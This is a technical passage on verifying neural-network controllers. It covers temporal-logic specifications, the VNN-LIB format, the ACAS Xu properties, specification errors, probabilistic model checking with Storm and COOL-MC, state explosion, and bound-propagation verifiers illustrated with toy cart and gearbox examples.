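R5 and R6 forbid sequences of actions. Van Wesel and Goodloe make "too quickly" precise by choosing a number $\eta$ and forbidding any two shifts with fewer than $\eta$ "stay" actions between them. If $\eta$ is at least 1, R6 includes R5. The policy alone isn't enough to check whether the controller obeys these rules, because it doesn't determine which state follows a shift. A runtime monitor avoids this problem by checking the actions as they happen.

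Another solution is to put the history into the state, though this makes the state space larger. If the controller's inputs included the number of steps since the last shift, R6 would become a forbidden action, namely shifting when that number is too low. ACAS Xu includes the previous advisory as one of its seven variables, so a rule about which advisory may follow which concerns only a single decision.

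Temporal logic can express requirements on a whole trajectory, the sequence of states and actions that a run produces. The most common version is linear temporal logic, which Pnueli introduced in 1977. It adds operators for time to ordinary logic. $\mathbf{G}\,p$ means that $p$ holds at every step from now on, $\mathbf{F}\,p$ that it holds now or at some later step, and $\mathbf{X}\,p$ that it holds at the next step. $p\,\mathbf{U}\,q$ means that $q$ eventually holds and that $p$ holds at every step until then. R3 and R5 become

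$$\mathbf{G}\,(\text{rpm} \le 6000) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbf{G}\,(\text{shift} \rightarrow \mathbf{X}\,\neg\text{shift}).$$

Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021), in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish safety properties, by which something bad never happens, from liveness properties, by which something good eventually does. Their example is Aurora, a neural network that decides how fast a computer sends data over the internet. When the connection is excellent, with no lost packets and almost no delay, Aurora should not lower its sending rate. If the connection stays excellent, Aurora should always eventually raise the rate:

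$$\mathbf{G}\,(\text{excellent} \rightarrow \neg\text{lower}) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbf{G}\,\text{excellent} \rightarrow \mathbf{G}\,\mathbf{F}\,\text{raise}$$

A single step can violate the safety property, but no finite run can violate the liveness property, because Aurora could still raise the rate later. An engineer who needs to detect violations in a finite run could instead require a rise within, say, ten steps, which turns the requirement into a safety property.

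Temporal formulas generally need a plant model, but Aurora's safety property does not. Aurora's inputs already contain statistics from its recent decisions, so the property concerns one decision at a time despite the $\mathbf{G}$. The liveness property does need a model of how one input leads to the next. Amir and colleagues use a loose model in which, at each step, the oldest statistics drop out and new ones enter.

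In an uncertain environment, an absolute requirement such as R3 may be impossible to prove. Van Wesel and Goodloe suggest requiring instead that the gearbox cause the engine to exceed 6,000 rpm with a probability of at most $10^{-5}$. A probabilistic model checker such as PRISM can check such formulas, but it needs a plant model that gives the probability of each transition, not just a list of possible ones. If the model comes from training data, the result also depends on the training environment being representative.

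The bound must also specify a period. If it applies to each shift, and the shifts are independent, the chance of at least one violation in 1,000 shifts is about 1%. A bound on the violation rate is a different kind of claim. It limits the share of an input region in which the controller breaks a property, and it requires a decision about how to weight the inputs but no plant model.

### The VNN-LIB format

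Most tools that verify neural networks can read properties in a common format called VNN-LIB. The network itself is in a separate file, usually in the ONNX format. After a line that gives the version number, the cart's braking rule could look like this in VNN-LIB 2.0:

```
(declare-network cart
  (declare-input X real [1,2])
  (declare-output Y real [1,2]))
(assert (>= X[0,0] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[0,0] 3.0))
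(assert (== X[0,1] 2.0))
(assert (>= Y[0,0] Y[0,1]))
```

The two inputs are the distance and the speed, and the two outputs are the scores for coasting and braking. The last line negates the requirement because the query describes a violation, in which the cart is within 3 m of the wall at 2 m/s and coasting scores at least as high as braking. If the tool returns "satisfiable", it has found such a state and the property fails. If it returns "unsatisfiable", no such state exists and the property holds. Someone who forgets to negate the requirement will get "satisfiable" from any network that brakes somewhere in the region, and it is easy to mistake that result for either a violation or a proof that the property holds.

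*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) set out to fix serious faults in version 1.0 of the format. Version 1.0 had no formal grammar, so different tools accepted incompatible variants. It had no formal semantics either, so nobody could prove that a tool had answered the right question. It also gave authors no way to say which kind of numbers they meant. Networks run on rounded floating-point numbers, but many tools analyse them as if the arithmetic were exact, and a proof about exact arithmetic may not hold for the running controller. In version 2.0, the type `real`, which the cart's query uses, explicitly permits tools to treat the arithmetic as exact. To make a claim about the network as it runs, an author writes `float32` or another machine type.

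Version 1.0 could also describe only one network at a time. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that this excludes properties that compare several runs of a network, unless the user has special tooling. One such property is that if the cart brakes at some distance, it also brakes at every shorter distance at the same speed. A violation is a pair of states, so the query needs two copies of the network. Version 2.0 allows this and lets the user declare that the copies are identical, so that a tool can reuse its analysis of one for the other.

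Tool support for the new version has grown quickly but is still incomplete. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) reports that every benchmark in the regular track came with a version 2.0 specification, although tools fell back on version 1.0 when a specification used constructs they didn't support.

### The ten ACAS Xu properties

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) contains the best-known set of behavioural properties for a learned controller. The paper introduced a solver for ReLU networks and tested it on the 45 small ACAS Xu networks, one for each combination of previous advisory and time until loss of vertical separation.

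These networks score each advisory, and the aircraft follows the one with the lowest score. Julian and colleagues' paper on compressing the tables uses the opposite convention, in which the highest score is best.

| | Situation | Required of the scores | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder over 55,947 ft away and much slower | "Clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | Proved on 41 networks, timed out on 4 |
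| 2 | Same | "Clear of conflict" is not the highest (worst) | Proved on 1, failed on 35 |
| 3 | Intruder 1,500–1,800 ft straight ahead, approaching | "Clear of conflict" is not the lowest | Proved on 42 |
| 4 | Same distance and direction, intruder flying away but slower | "Clear of conflict" is not the lowest | Proved on 42 |
| 5 | Intruder 250–400 ft away, approaching from the left | "Strong right" is the lowest | Proved on 1 |
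| 6 | Intruder 12,000–62,000 ft away, not ahead | "Clear of conflict" is the lowest | Proved on 1 |
| 7 | Vertical separation lasts another 100 s, intruder anywhere within 60,760 ft | Neither strong turn is the lowest | Timed out on 1 |
| 8 | Same time, previous advisory "weak left", intruder behind to the right | "Weak left" or "clear of conflict" is the lowest | Failed on 1 |
| 9 | Previous advisory "weak right", intruder 2,000–7,000 ft away, ahead to the right | "Strong left" is the lowest | Proved on 1 |
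| 10 | Previous advisory "strong left", intruder 36,000–60,760 ft away | "Clear of conflict" is the lowest | Proved on 1 |

Property 1 limits the score for "clear of conflict" but doesn't determine which advisory the aircraft follows. If "clear of conflict" scores 1,400, the property holds, but the aircraft will still turn if a turn has a lower score, such as 1,000. Property 2 compares the scores but also leaves the advisory open, because an option that isn't the worst may not be the best. Only properties 3 to 10 constrain the advisory itself.

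The sign convention matters when copying these properties. Property 3 rules out ignoring an intruder that is flying straight at the aircraft. Applied unchanged to a network in which the highest score wins, it would only require that ignoring the intruder ("clear of conflict") not be the worst option. A network that ignores the intruder would then pass, and a good network that ranks "clear of conflict" last would fail.

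Properties 2 and 8 both failed, but the fault was in the network for property 8 and in the specification for property 2. The counterexample to property 8 was a state in which the network disagreed with the lookup table, and Katz and colleagues planned to retrain the network. They decided that the failures of property 2 were acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, and all 36 networks in that test covered cases where the previous advisory was a turn.

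### How specifications go wrong

Property 2's region was too wide, and the usual sign of this is a counterexample that experts consider acceptable. A wide region can also make the solver time out. Property 7 allows the intruder to be in any direction with any heading, and Katz and colleagues attribute its timeout partly to this large input domain.

A region that is too narrow is harder to notice, because the proof succeeds. The failures appear later, in simulation or in service, in states just outside the region. Geng, Wang and colleagues argue in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2025) that the common practice of specifying correct behaviour only in a small neighbourhood around each reference data point is too restrictive to verify unseen data.

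In the extreme case, no real state meets the precondition. Suppose someone proves that the gearbox never shifts up in fifth gear at 2 m/s with the engine above 5,000 rpm. Each value is possible on its own, but the gear ratio rules out the combination, so the proof covers no state that occurs in driving. The tool still reports "unsatisfiable", as it would for a useful property. One check is to remove the condition on the outputs and run the query again. If the bounds contradict each other, the answer will still be "unsatisfiable". This check won't detect physically impossible combinations, because finding those requires a plant model or recorded data.

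In *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems*, Chaudhary, Lin and colleagues (2024) compared the properties that the 2023 verification competition used for video streaming and internet congestion control with states recorded from conventional controllers. None of the recorded states met any of the properties' preconditions. This is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that the properties are useless. Collision-avoidance specifications are meant for near-collisions, which are also rare in flight records.

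Requirements can also conflict. Suppose the gearbox has just shifted up to second gear and the engine is back at 5,900 rpm and climbing. R3 requires another shift up, but R6 forbids it. In fifth gear, R2 forbids the only shift that would slow the engine. If each requirement is checked separately, the conflict looks like a training problem because every new version of the controller fails one requirement or the other. For rules about single decisions, an engineer can search for a state in which the rules together forbid every action, without involving the network. Finding the conflict with R3 also requires a plant model to work out which actions would let the engine exceed its limit.

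Other requirements, such as the one against erratic behaviour, cannot be stated formally. With $\eta = 3$, a gearbox could shift up, wait three steps, shift down, wait three steps and repeat this for the whole journey without breaking R5 or R6. This gap in the specification becomes apparent only when someone watches the car and objects to how it shifts.

A specification can also require similar states to get the same action, but not everywhere, because any useful controller has to switch actions somewhere, and neighbouring states on either side of that border get different actions. Katz and colleagues therefore test the rule around individual points. Around one of their five points, the advisory stayed the same for input changes of up to 0.025 but not for changes of up to 0.05. They also define a version for all inputs, which limits how much the scores may change instead of requiring the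 same advisory, but they could prove it only for small networks.

### Generating specifications from existing controllers

Learned controllers often replace conventional ones that engineers have trusted for years, and engineers can derive specifications from the old controller's behaviour. Chaudhary and colleagues do this for Aurora and for Pensieve, a network that chooses among six video qualities for streaming, using two conventional controllers as references for each.

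Their method divides the input space into equal boxes and keeps those where it has enough observations of both references. In each box, it allows any output that either reference chose, and it discards boxes where this would allow every output. It then groups neighbouring boxes and draws the smallest possible region around each group. This produced 30 specifications for Pensieve in under 30 seconds. One of them requires the network to choose one of the two lowest qualities when the buffer holds 4 to 5 seconds of video and recent downloads have been slow.

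These specifications cover far more of the references' behaviour than earlier hand-written ones. For a simple streaming controller that relies mainly on the buffer, they applied to 96% of test observations, compared with 1% for the hand-written rules. For the other streaming reference, the figures were 59% and 7%, but it violated the generated specifications in 13% of the cases they covered, even though they were derived from its behaviour.

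Chaudhary and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, on three versions of the Pensieve network. The largest satisfied one specification and failed 28, and the verifier timed out on one other. The smallest satisfied five and failed 20. On recorded test data, the largest network had obeyed the specifications in 98% of the cases they covered, so ordinary testing would have made it look almost perfect.

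Some of the failures are real faults in the networks. In one, the buffer held a single four-second piece of video and the last download had been slow, yet the network chose the highest quality, where the simple reference controller would have chosen the lowest. Other failures may result from faults in the specifications. These constrain only the buffer and the last three download times, and let the other inputs take any value in their observed ranges, so a counterexample may combine values that never occur together. The networks are also supposed to outperform the reference controllers, which sometimes means choosing differently. Chaudhary and colleagues call the specifications guidance rather than strict requirements.

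For Aurora, the method produced only one specification. It allows the network to raise or lower its sending rate but not to leave it unchanged, which is a much weaker requirement than the safety property above. The verifier timed out on this specification for all three versions of Aurora.

Where no reference controller exists, labelled data can take its place. *AutoSpec* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) trains a decision tree on the data and turns each branch into an input region with an expected output. Jin and colleagues compared the results with human-written rules for predicting network speed from four past measurements. By their measure, the human rules covered only 39% of the test data, but about 90% of the covered points obeyed them. The generated rules covered almost all the data, but only 72% of it obeyed them. A perfect predictor would therefore fail many of these specifications,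 so an expert would have to review them before using them to accept or reject a network. A simple grid did slightly better than the decision tree on this task, but timed out on problems with 78 or more inputs.

The reference can also be a controller model already proved safe. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) starts from such a model, which describes the accelerations a car may choose near another vehicle. A neural network with three outputs selects braking, constant speed or acceleration. The specification requires the model to permit every transition the network can produce. A network that satisfies it inherits the model's closed-loop guarantee, so the proof about individual decisions also rules out collisions over time, as far as the plant model is accurate.

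## Checking every state one by one

The most direct way to check a behavioural specification is to try the controller in every state the specification covers. A program lists the states, runs the controller on each one and compares the resulting action with the specification. If every action complies, the specification holds.

The toy gearbox is small enough for this. Suppose its speed takes whole values from 0 to 30 m/s and its engine speed runs from 1,000 to 6,000 rpm in steps of 500. With five gears, that makes 31 × 11 × 5 = 1,705 states. The rule against shifting down in first gear covers 341 of them, and a few lines of code can check it:

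```
violations = []
for speed in range(0, 31):
    for rpm in range(1000, 6001, 500):
        if controller(speed, rpm, gear=1) == "down":
            violations.append((speed, rpm))
```

If the list is empty at the end, the rule holds. Otherwise, it contains every violation, whereas a solver typically returns a single counterexample. The engineer can see whether the violations cluster, and can discard any in physically impossible states, such as 30 m/s in first gear at 1,000 rpm.

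The program doesn't depend on the controller's internal workings, so it works equally well for a table, a network or hand-written code. It also runs the controller in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, so its result holds for the finished product as long as the product uses the same software and hardware.

At a million evaluations a second, a program can try all 120 million points of the ACAS Xu grid in two minutes. That covers every answer the original lookup table can give, because the table uses the nearest grid point. The neural network also computes new scores for every distance and angle between the grid points, and any of these could produce a bad advisory that the program would miss. A computer can represent only finitely many inputs, but five 32-bit numbers have about 10^48 combinations, which is too many to try. Some engineers avoid the problem by building controllers that round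 their inputs to a finite grid.

### Following the controller from its starting point

Listing states works for rules about single decisions. Closed-loop properties such as "the cart never reaches the wall" also need a plant model, and the standard way to check them is model checking. Starting from the initial states, a model checker computes the controller's action in each state and uses the plant model to find which states can follow. It repeats this for each new state until no more appear. It then searches the resulting graph, which contains every state reachable under this controller and the transitions between them, for bad states.

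If the plant behaves randomly, the links in the graph have probabilities, and the graph is a Markov chain. Suppose the cart's brakes slip one time in ten, which leaves its speed unchanged for that second. The cart starts 5 m from the wall at 2 m/s. Its controller lets it coast when the wall is more than 3 m away and brakes otherwise.

| State | Action | What can follow | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
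| 5 m, 2 m/s | Coast | 3 m, 2 m/s | 0.109 |
| 3 m, 2 m/s | Brake | 2 m, 1 m/s (0.9) or 1 m, 2 m/s (0.1) | 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.109 |
| 2 m, 1 m/s | Brake | Stop (0.9) or 1 m, 1 m/s (0.1) | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 |
| 1 m, 1 m/s | Brake | Stop (0.9) or crash (0.1) | 0.1 |
| 1 m, 2 m/s | Brake | Crash | 1 |

The program works down the table to find the states and back up to find the probabilities. Each probability is the average of those of the next states, weighted by how likely they are:

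$$p(s) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, \pi(s))\, p(s')$$

Here $p$ is 1 if the cart has crashed and 0 if it has stopped. If the graph contains loops, the equations depend on each other, so the program has to solve them together, usually by repeated approximation.

A model checker can also replace the controller's action in each state with the best one. For the cart, that means braking at 5 m as well, which lowers the risk from 10.9% to about 1.1%. No controller can do better in this model, so the difference between the two figures is the risk due to the controller.

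Requirements for such systems are usually written as bounds in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL). For example, $P_{\le 0.05}(\mathbf{F}\,\text{crash})$ requires that the probability of ever crashing be at most 5%, and the cart's controller violates it. Storm, a widely used probabilistic model checker, computes such probabilities to a chosen precision. The tutorial *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) shows why the precision matters, using a children's board game in which players pick fruit before a raven arrives. Storm computes the best chance of winning as 0.631 at the default precision of 10^-6, but as 0.582 at a precision of 0.1.

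### Experiments with COOL-MC

Storm doesn't run neural networks itself. *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) introduced a tool that connects Storm to trained policies. COOL-MC gets the policy's action in each state it reaches, adds only the states that can follow that action, and passes the finished Markov chain to Storm.

In a later paper also titled *COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) used the tool on a policy for maintaining three bridges over 20 years with a shared budget. That paper's results appear here alongside some from the original paper. The times include both building and checking the graph.

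| Task | States any controller could reach | States this policy reaches | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi with limited fuel | 8,576 | 252 | 5 s |
| Stock trading | 14,760 | 130 | Under 1 s |
| Bridge maintenance | 156,579 | 27,856 | 51 s |
| Collision avoidance, 10 × 10 grid | 1,077,628 | 1,000,000 | 56 min |
| Collision avoidance, 11 × 11 grid | 1,885,813 | 1,771,561 | 70 min |
| Collision avoidance, 12 × 12 grid | 3,148,444 | 2,985,984 | Built in 110 min, check failed |

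How much a policy reduces the number of reachable states depends on the task. The taxi goes where its controller sends it, so it visits only 3% of the possible states. In collision avoidance, two obstacles move around the grid whatever the controller does, so the policy reaches 93% of the states. The agent and the two obstacles have two coordinates each, which gives 10^6 states on the smallest grid and 12^6 on the largest.

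Following a policy saves memory even there, because the graph has only one action per state. On the 10 × 10 grid, this cut the number of transitions from 119 million to 29 million. Storm ran out of memory on the full model but could check the policy, on a laptop with 8 GB. Building the graph took nearly all the time, and the check itself took under four minutes.

The bridge variables have about 1.8 million combinations. These include each bridge's condition on a scale from 0 to 9, the remaining budget and the year. Most combinations can never occur, and the trained policy reaches only about 1.5% of them. COOL-MC found a 3.55% probability that at least one bridge fails within the 20 years, although the full model shows that a controller could avoid failure entirely. (The deterioration rates are artificial, so these figures don't describe real bridges.)

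Gross also tested whether the policy neglects maintenance near the end of the 20 years, when later failures no longer count. He changed the policy's input to always show the last four-year budget cycle, and the failure probability rose to 7.5%. Simulation could have suggested this increase, but estimating the probability of a rare failure takes many simulated runs, while the model checker computes it directly.

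All these results depend on the plant model. In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) checked a treatment policy on a model built from about 17,000 patient records. The policy achieved the best survival probability possible in the model, but it relied mainly on the doses a patient had already received rather than on how the patient's condition was changing. Gross warns that this reliance may not carry over to patients outside the data.

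### Why the size of the network hardly matters

The bridge policy is a network with four hidden layers of 512 units and roughly 800,000 weights. COOL-MC runs the network once in each reachable state and records the action, without analysing the weights. A network ten times as large would take longer to run, but the graph would grow only if the network's decisions led to more states.

Methods that reason about the network itself are much more sensitive to its size. In *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2022) translate every unit into constraints for an optimisation program. Their networks had two hidden layers of 32 or 64 units, and within a three-hour limit they could typically look only 6 to 20 steps ahead. But their method covers continuous states, which COOL-MC can't handle.

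Policies that choose actions at random are harder for COOL-MC, because the program has to follow every action that has a positive probability. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, weight each action's outcomes by the probability that the policy chooses it:

$$P(s' \mid s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a)$$

In their example, a policy goes up with probability 0.3 and down with probability 0.7. Going up leads to a certain state with probability 0.8, and going down leads to the same state with probability 0.4. The overall probability of moving to that state is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.52.

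The original version of COOL-MC followed only the most probable action in each state, which can give the wrong answer. In a simplified version of the video game Crazy Climber, Gross and Spieker found that a policy restricted to its most probable actions reaches 8,192 states and never collides with a falling object. The policy as trained reaches 40,960 states and collides with probability 1. The property sets no time limit, so even a small chance of collision at every step could eventually add up to certainty. The full check took 22 minutes instead of two and a half. The shorter check is reliable only if the finished controller always takes its most probable action.

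### Language models as controllers

COOL-MC only needs an action for each state, so the controller can be a large language model. In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) turn each state into a written prompt, ask the model what to do and parse its reply into an action. They fix the random seed so that the same prompt always gets the same reply. The check therefore covers one combination of model, prompt, seed and parser, and changing any of these could change the result.

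The experiments covered five small open models and three simple tasks. In Frozen Lake, the controller has to cross a 4 × 4 grid of slippery ice without falling into a hole. Four of the models fell in with a probability of 96–98%, compared with 18% for a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The fifth, a version of Mistral, never fell in, but it also never reached the goal, which is six moves from the start, because it reached only four states. A specification that only forbids falling in would accept this controller.

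These scores are weak evidence about current models, but the running times show the main difficulty with the method. The reinforcement learning policy for stock trading reached 130 states, and checking it took less than a second. The small Llama model reached 691 states on the same task, and checking it took 11 minutes. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, took over four hours to cover the 17 states of Frozen Lake (about 15 minutes per state). It did not finish the trading task in five hours. Even at one second per reply, a million states would take more than 11 days.

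The method also requires a model with no memory, whose decisions depend only on the current state. A language model working as an agent usually has a transcript of what it has done so far. An engineer could include that transcript in the state, but then almost every history would be a separate state.

Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, avoids the slow replies by having language models write the controller instead of acting as the controller. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro read a description of the task and directly wrote the weights of a small neural network, which COOL-MC then checked. In all 18 runs on three tasks, the network achieved the highest possible probability of success.

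Gross also measured how often each network chose an optimal action. Two networks for the taxi task did so in only 39% of states but still completed both of the taxi's jobs with probability 1, because their mistakes were in states that didn't affect the outcome.

The reverse happened with a stricter requirement: the taxi must complete both jobs and never carry a passenger when it has less than four units of fuel. One network chose an optimal action in 37.9% of states and met the requirement with probability 1. A language model then edited the weights to correct the mistakes. This raised the share of states with an optimal action to 98.4%, but the probability of meeting the requirement fell to 0. A single wrong action in a state the taxi always passes through can cause this. After feedback from the model checker, the language model restored the probability to 1.

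A check of the reachable states also gives no information about any other state. Gross checked the six networks written for two taxi jobs on a version with three. Four of them completed the third job with probability 1, and the other two with probability 0. The two that failed had faults in states that occur only after the second job, when the original task had already ended. In service, a sensor fault or an unmodelled disturbance could likewise put the system in a state that the plant model never produced.

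### How the number of states multiplies

Any method that lists states soon becomes impractical because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables, a problem called state explosion. Twenty variables with ten levels each have 10^20 combinations. At a billion evaluations a second, checking them all would take over 3,000 years. A million computers running at that speed could finish in 28 hours, but six more such variables would bring the time back to over 3,000 years.

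Memory is a problem too. A program that follows transitions has to remember which states it has visited, or it may loop forever. With 10^20 states, even one bit per state takes 12.5 million terabytes.

The numbers of states of a system's components multiply in the same way, because each state of the whole system includes the state of every component. Gordon (2000), in *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, gives the example of a planetary mission with two rovers and a lander. Each rover has two states, such as collecting and delivering, and the lander has three, so the whole system has 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 states. Adding twenty more two-state rovers would raise this to over 12 million.

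Gross (2025), in *Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking*, measured the effect in a game where players take turns choosing between two gambles. Without fixed policies, Storm could check the game with 23 players, which has 100,663,296 states, but ran out of memory with 24. The state count for 23 players equals 12 × 2^23, which is consistent with each player adding one yes-or-no variable, such as whether the player is still in the game.

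Gross was able to check games with over 100 players by following the trained policies. With 100 players, the policies reached just 100 states, and the check took about five minutes. This case is unusually favourable because very little is random once the players follow their trained policies.

A Pokémon battle between two trained players is harder to check, because attacks can miss and the damage varies. Gross's check of a whole battle had not finished after 24 hours. He could check only the end of a battle, with 20 hit points and one healing item left, where the trained policies reached 6,720 states. Without fixed policies, the model of even that ending had 31.5 million states, too many to fit in memory.

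### Symbolic model checking

Some model checkers have handled far larger systems. Gordon cites work from 1994 in which Burch and colleagues checked a system with 10^120 states. That is too many to list, so symbolic model checking uses formulas to describe whole sets of states. It usually stores these formulas as binary decision diagrams, the same kind of flowchart that Boniol and colleagues used to compress the ACAS Xu tables.

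Suppose a system has 400 yes-or-no variables. The set of states in which the first variable is "no" has 2^399 members, or about 10^120, but its diagram needs only one test. Another diagram describes which states can follow which. In one operation, the program combines the two diagrams to find every state that can follow any member of the set. It adds these states to the set and repeats the operation until the set stops growing. The amount of computation depends mainly on the size of the diagrams, not on the number of states.

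The diagrams stay small only if the system is regular. Burch and colleagues worked on digital circuits, in which many similar parts each follow a simple rule and a bit's next value often depends on only a few other bits. Board games can be regular too. Storm represents the 22,469 states of Volk and colleagues' fruit-picking game with a diagram of 88 nodes, and its 44,954 transitions with a diagram of 946 nodes.

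A trained network seldom has this structure. A diagram tests one bit after another and can merge two branches only if the difference between them no longer affects the answer. If a unit adds up 40 yes-or-no inputs with unrelated weights, its running total after 20 inputs can have about a million different values. Many of these may still lead to different answers, so the diagram may need a separate branch for each. A network contains hundreds of such units, and its action depends on all of them.

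A policy can also be irregular because it makes arbitrary choices. Volk and colleagues tried to summarise an optimal policy for the fruit game as a decision tree, and the tree had 15 layers. They attribute this partly to the policy's arbitrary choices and partly to the tree's tests, which couldn't directly check which type of fruit had the most pieces left. Once they added such tests and searched for a policy that a small tree could represent, they found one within a minute. That policy is roughly to pick whichever fruit is most plentiful. A trained network has a similar problem wherever the action gap is small, because tiny errors in its values determine which action it takes.

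Some decision rules are regular. Boniol and colleagues greatly compressed the ACAS Xu tables without changing any advisory, so the tables must contain a lot of repetition. An engineer could try the same with a network by recording its advisory at every grid point and compressing the results. Later checks would be faster, but the engineer would first have to run the network at every point, which is feasible for 120 million points but not for 10^20.

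## Checking whole regions of continuous states

The cart's distance to the wall can be any number between 0 and 3 m, so no program can try every state in that range. A verifier can still cover them all, because a ReLU network has only finitely many patterns of "on" and "off" units. Within one pattern, the network is a linear function of its inputs, and a linear function over an interval has its lowest value at one of the ends. Each pattern therefore needs only one calculation, however many states it covers. The difficulty is the number of patterns, and verifiers differ mainly in how they avoid checking them one at a time.

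Suppose a tiny network with invented weights controls the cart at 2 m/s. Its only input is the distance $d$, and it has two hidden units:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, d-1) \qquad\text{and}\qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, d-2)$$

Coasting scores $h_1$ and braking scores $1.2 + 2h_2$. The specification requires braking to score higher at every distance from 0 to 3 m. Braking does score higher throughout this range, but at 2 m the margin is only 0.2 (1.2 versus 1).

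### Constraint solving

A constraint solver looks for a violation, which here is a distance at which $1.2 + 2h_2 \le h_1$. Two units have four patterns.

| $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Distances | A violation would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 0–1 m | 1.2 ≤ 0, which is false |
| On | Off | 1–2 m | 1.2 ≤ d − 1, so at least 2.2 m |
| On | On | 2–3 m | 1.2 + 2(d − 2) ≤ d − 1, so at most 1.8 m |
| Off | On | None | – |

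The property holds if no pattern of active and inactive units allows a violation. But each ACAS Xu network has 300 units, so it has up to 2^300 patterns, or about 10^90.

Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues tested on those networks, avoids most of these cases by delaying the decision about which units are on. It first ignores the link between each unit's input and output. This leaves a set of linear constraints, which the simplex method, a standard algorithm, can usually solve quickly. For the cart, the solution might be a distance of 0 with $h_1 = 1.2$. This satisfies the inequality, but the network would never compute it, because $h_1$ is 0 at that distance.

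Reluplex then repairs the mismatch by changing one of the values. If it moves the cart to 2.2 m, $h_1$ really is 1.2, but $h_2$ is now 0.2, which raises the score for braking to 1.6. Matching that score requires a distance of 2.6 m, and the next repair would require 3.4 m, which is out of range. When repairs keep failing at the same unit, Reluplex splits the problem into two cases, one with the unit on and one with it off, and the unit is linear in each. If the linear constraints rule out a case early, Reluplex can skip every pattern in it.

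Later solvers have improved on this. NeuralSAT, one of the tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, uses clause learning, a technique from logic solvers. When a combination of units turns out to be impossible, such as $h_2$ on and $h_1$ off, the solver records the conflict and doesn't try that combination again.

### Bounding the difference between two scores

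A verifier can compute bounds that hold for the whole region instead of searching for a violation. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. For distances from 0 to 3 m, $h_1$ lies between 0 and 2 and $h_2$ between 0 and 1. Coasting therefore scores between 0 and 2, and braking between 1.2 and 3.2.

These ranges overlap, so they don't prove that braking always scores higher. They are already exact, so more precise ranges wouldn't help. Corsi and colleagues point out that even perfect bounds on each output can leave a ranking undecided.

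An even simpler network shows why. Its input $x$ lies between 0 and 1, and its outputs are $2x$ and $2x + 1$. Their ranges, [0, 2] and [1, 3], allow a first output of 1.8 and a second of 1.2, but no input produces both, because 1.8 requires $x = 0.9$ and 1.2 requires $x = 0.1$. Separate ranges don't record that both outputs come from the same input.

Bounding the difference keeps that information, as long as the verifier subtracts the formulas before it puts in the range:

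$$(2x + 1) - 2x = 1$$

The second output is always larger by exactly 1, so the ranking holds for every $x$. Subtracting the two outputs' separate ranges would show only that the difference lies between −1 and 3, which doesn't prove the ranking. In a real network, the scores are weighted sums of the last hidden units, so a verifier can subtract one set of weights from the other, treat the difference as a single output, and try to prove that it is positive throughout the region. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) puts every property into this form, $F(x) > 0$ for all $x$ in a box, and shows that many questions in control theory fit it.

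For the cart, the difference between the scores is

$$D = 1.2 - h_1 + 2h_2.$$

Intervals give a range of −0.8 to 3.2 for $D$, which is still inconclusive. The value −0.8 would require $h_1 = 2$, which happens only at 3 m, and $h_2 = 0$, which happens only up to 2 m. Subtracting the scores stopped the intervals from combining output values that cannot occur together, but they still combine such values for the hidden units.

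Linear bound propagation reduces this problem by bounding each unit with straight lines instead of numbers, so that the bounds still depend on the input. If a unit's input $z$ can range from a negative number $l$ to a positive number $u$, its output satisfies

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \max(0, z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}$$

for any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's bent graph, and the lower line passes beneath it. For the cart, these lines give $h_1 \le 2d/3$ and $h_2 \ge \alpha(d - 2)$, so

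$$D \ge 1.2 - \tfrac{2}{3}d + 2\alpha(d - 2).$$

With $\alpha = 0$, the right-hand side falls to −0.8 at 3 m, no better than with intervals. With $\alpha = 1$, it falls to −2.8 at 0 m. The best choice is $\alpha = 1/3$, which gives −0.13 at every distance. This is much closer to the true minimum of 0.2, but it is still negative.

The verifier α,β-CROWN chooses such slopes by gradient ascent, and the α in its name refers to them. The final step takes little computation even with many inputs, because a linear function over a box reaches its minimum when each input with a positive coefficient is at the lower end of its range and each input with a negative coefficient is at the upper end.

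### Splitting the region

When a bound is inconclusive, branch-and-bound splits the region and computes new bounds for each part. It discards the parts it can prove safe and splits the others again. If it finds a violating state, it stops and returns that state as a counterexample.

One split is enough for the cart. Between 0 and 1.5 m, $h_2$ is always off and $h_1$ is at most $d/3$, so $D$ is at least 0.7. Between 1.5 and 3 m, $h_1$ is always on and equals $d - 1$. Choosing $\alpha = 1/2$ then gives

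$$D \ge 1.2 - (d - 1) + (d - 2) = 0.2.$$

Both halves are safe, so braking scores higher at every distance. Splitting helps because units that could be on or off in the full region often stay on or stay off throughout a smaller one, which makes their bounds exact. Intervals alone can also prove this property, but only after repeated halving into six pieces instead of two.

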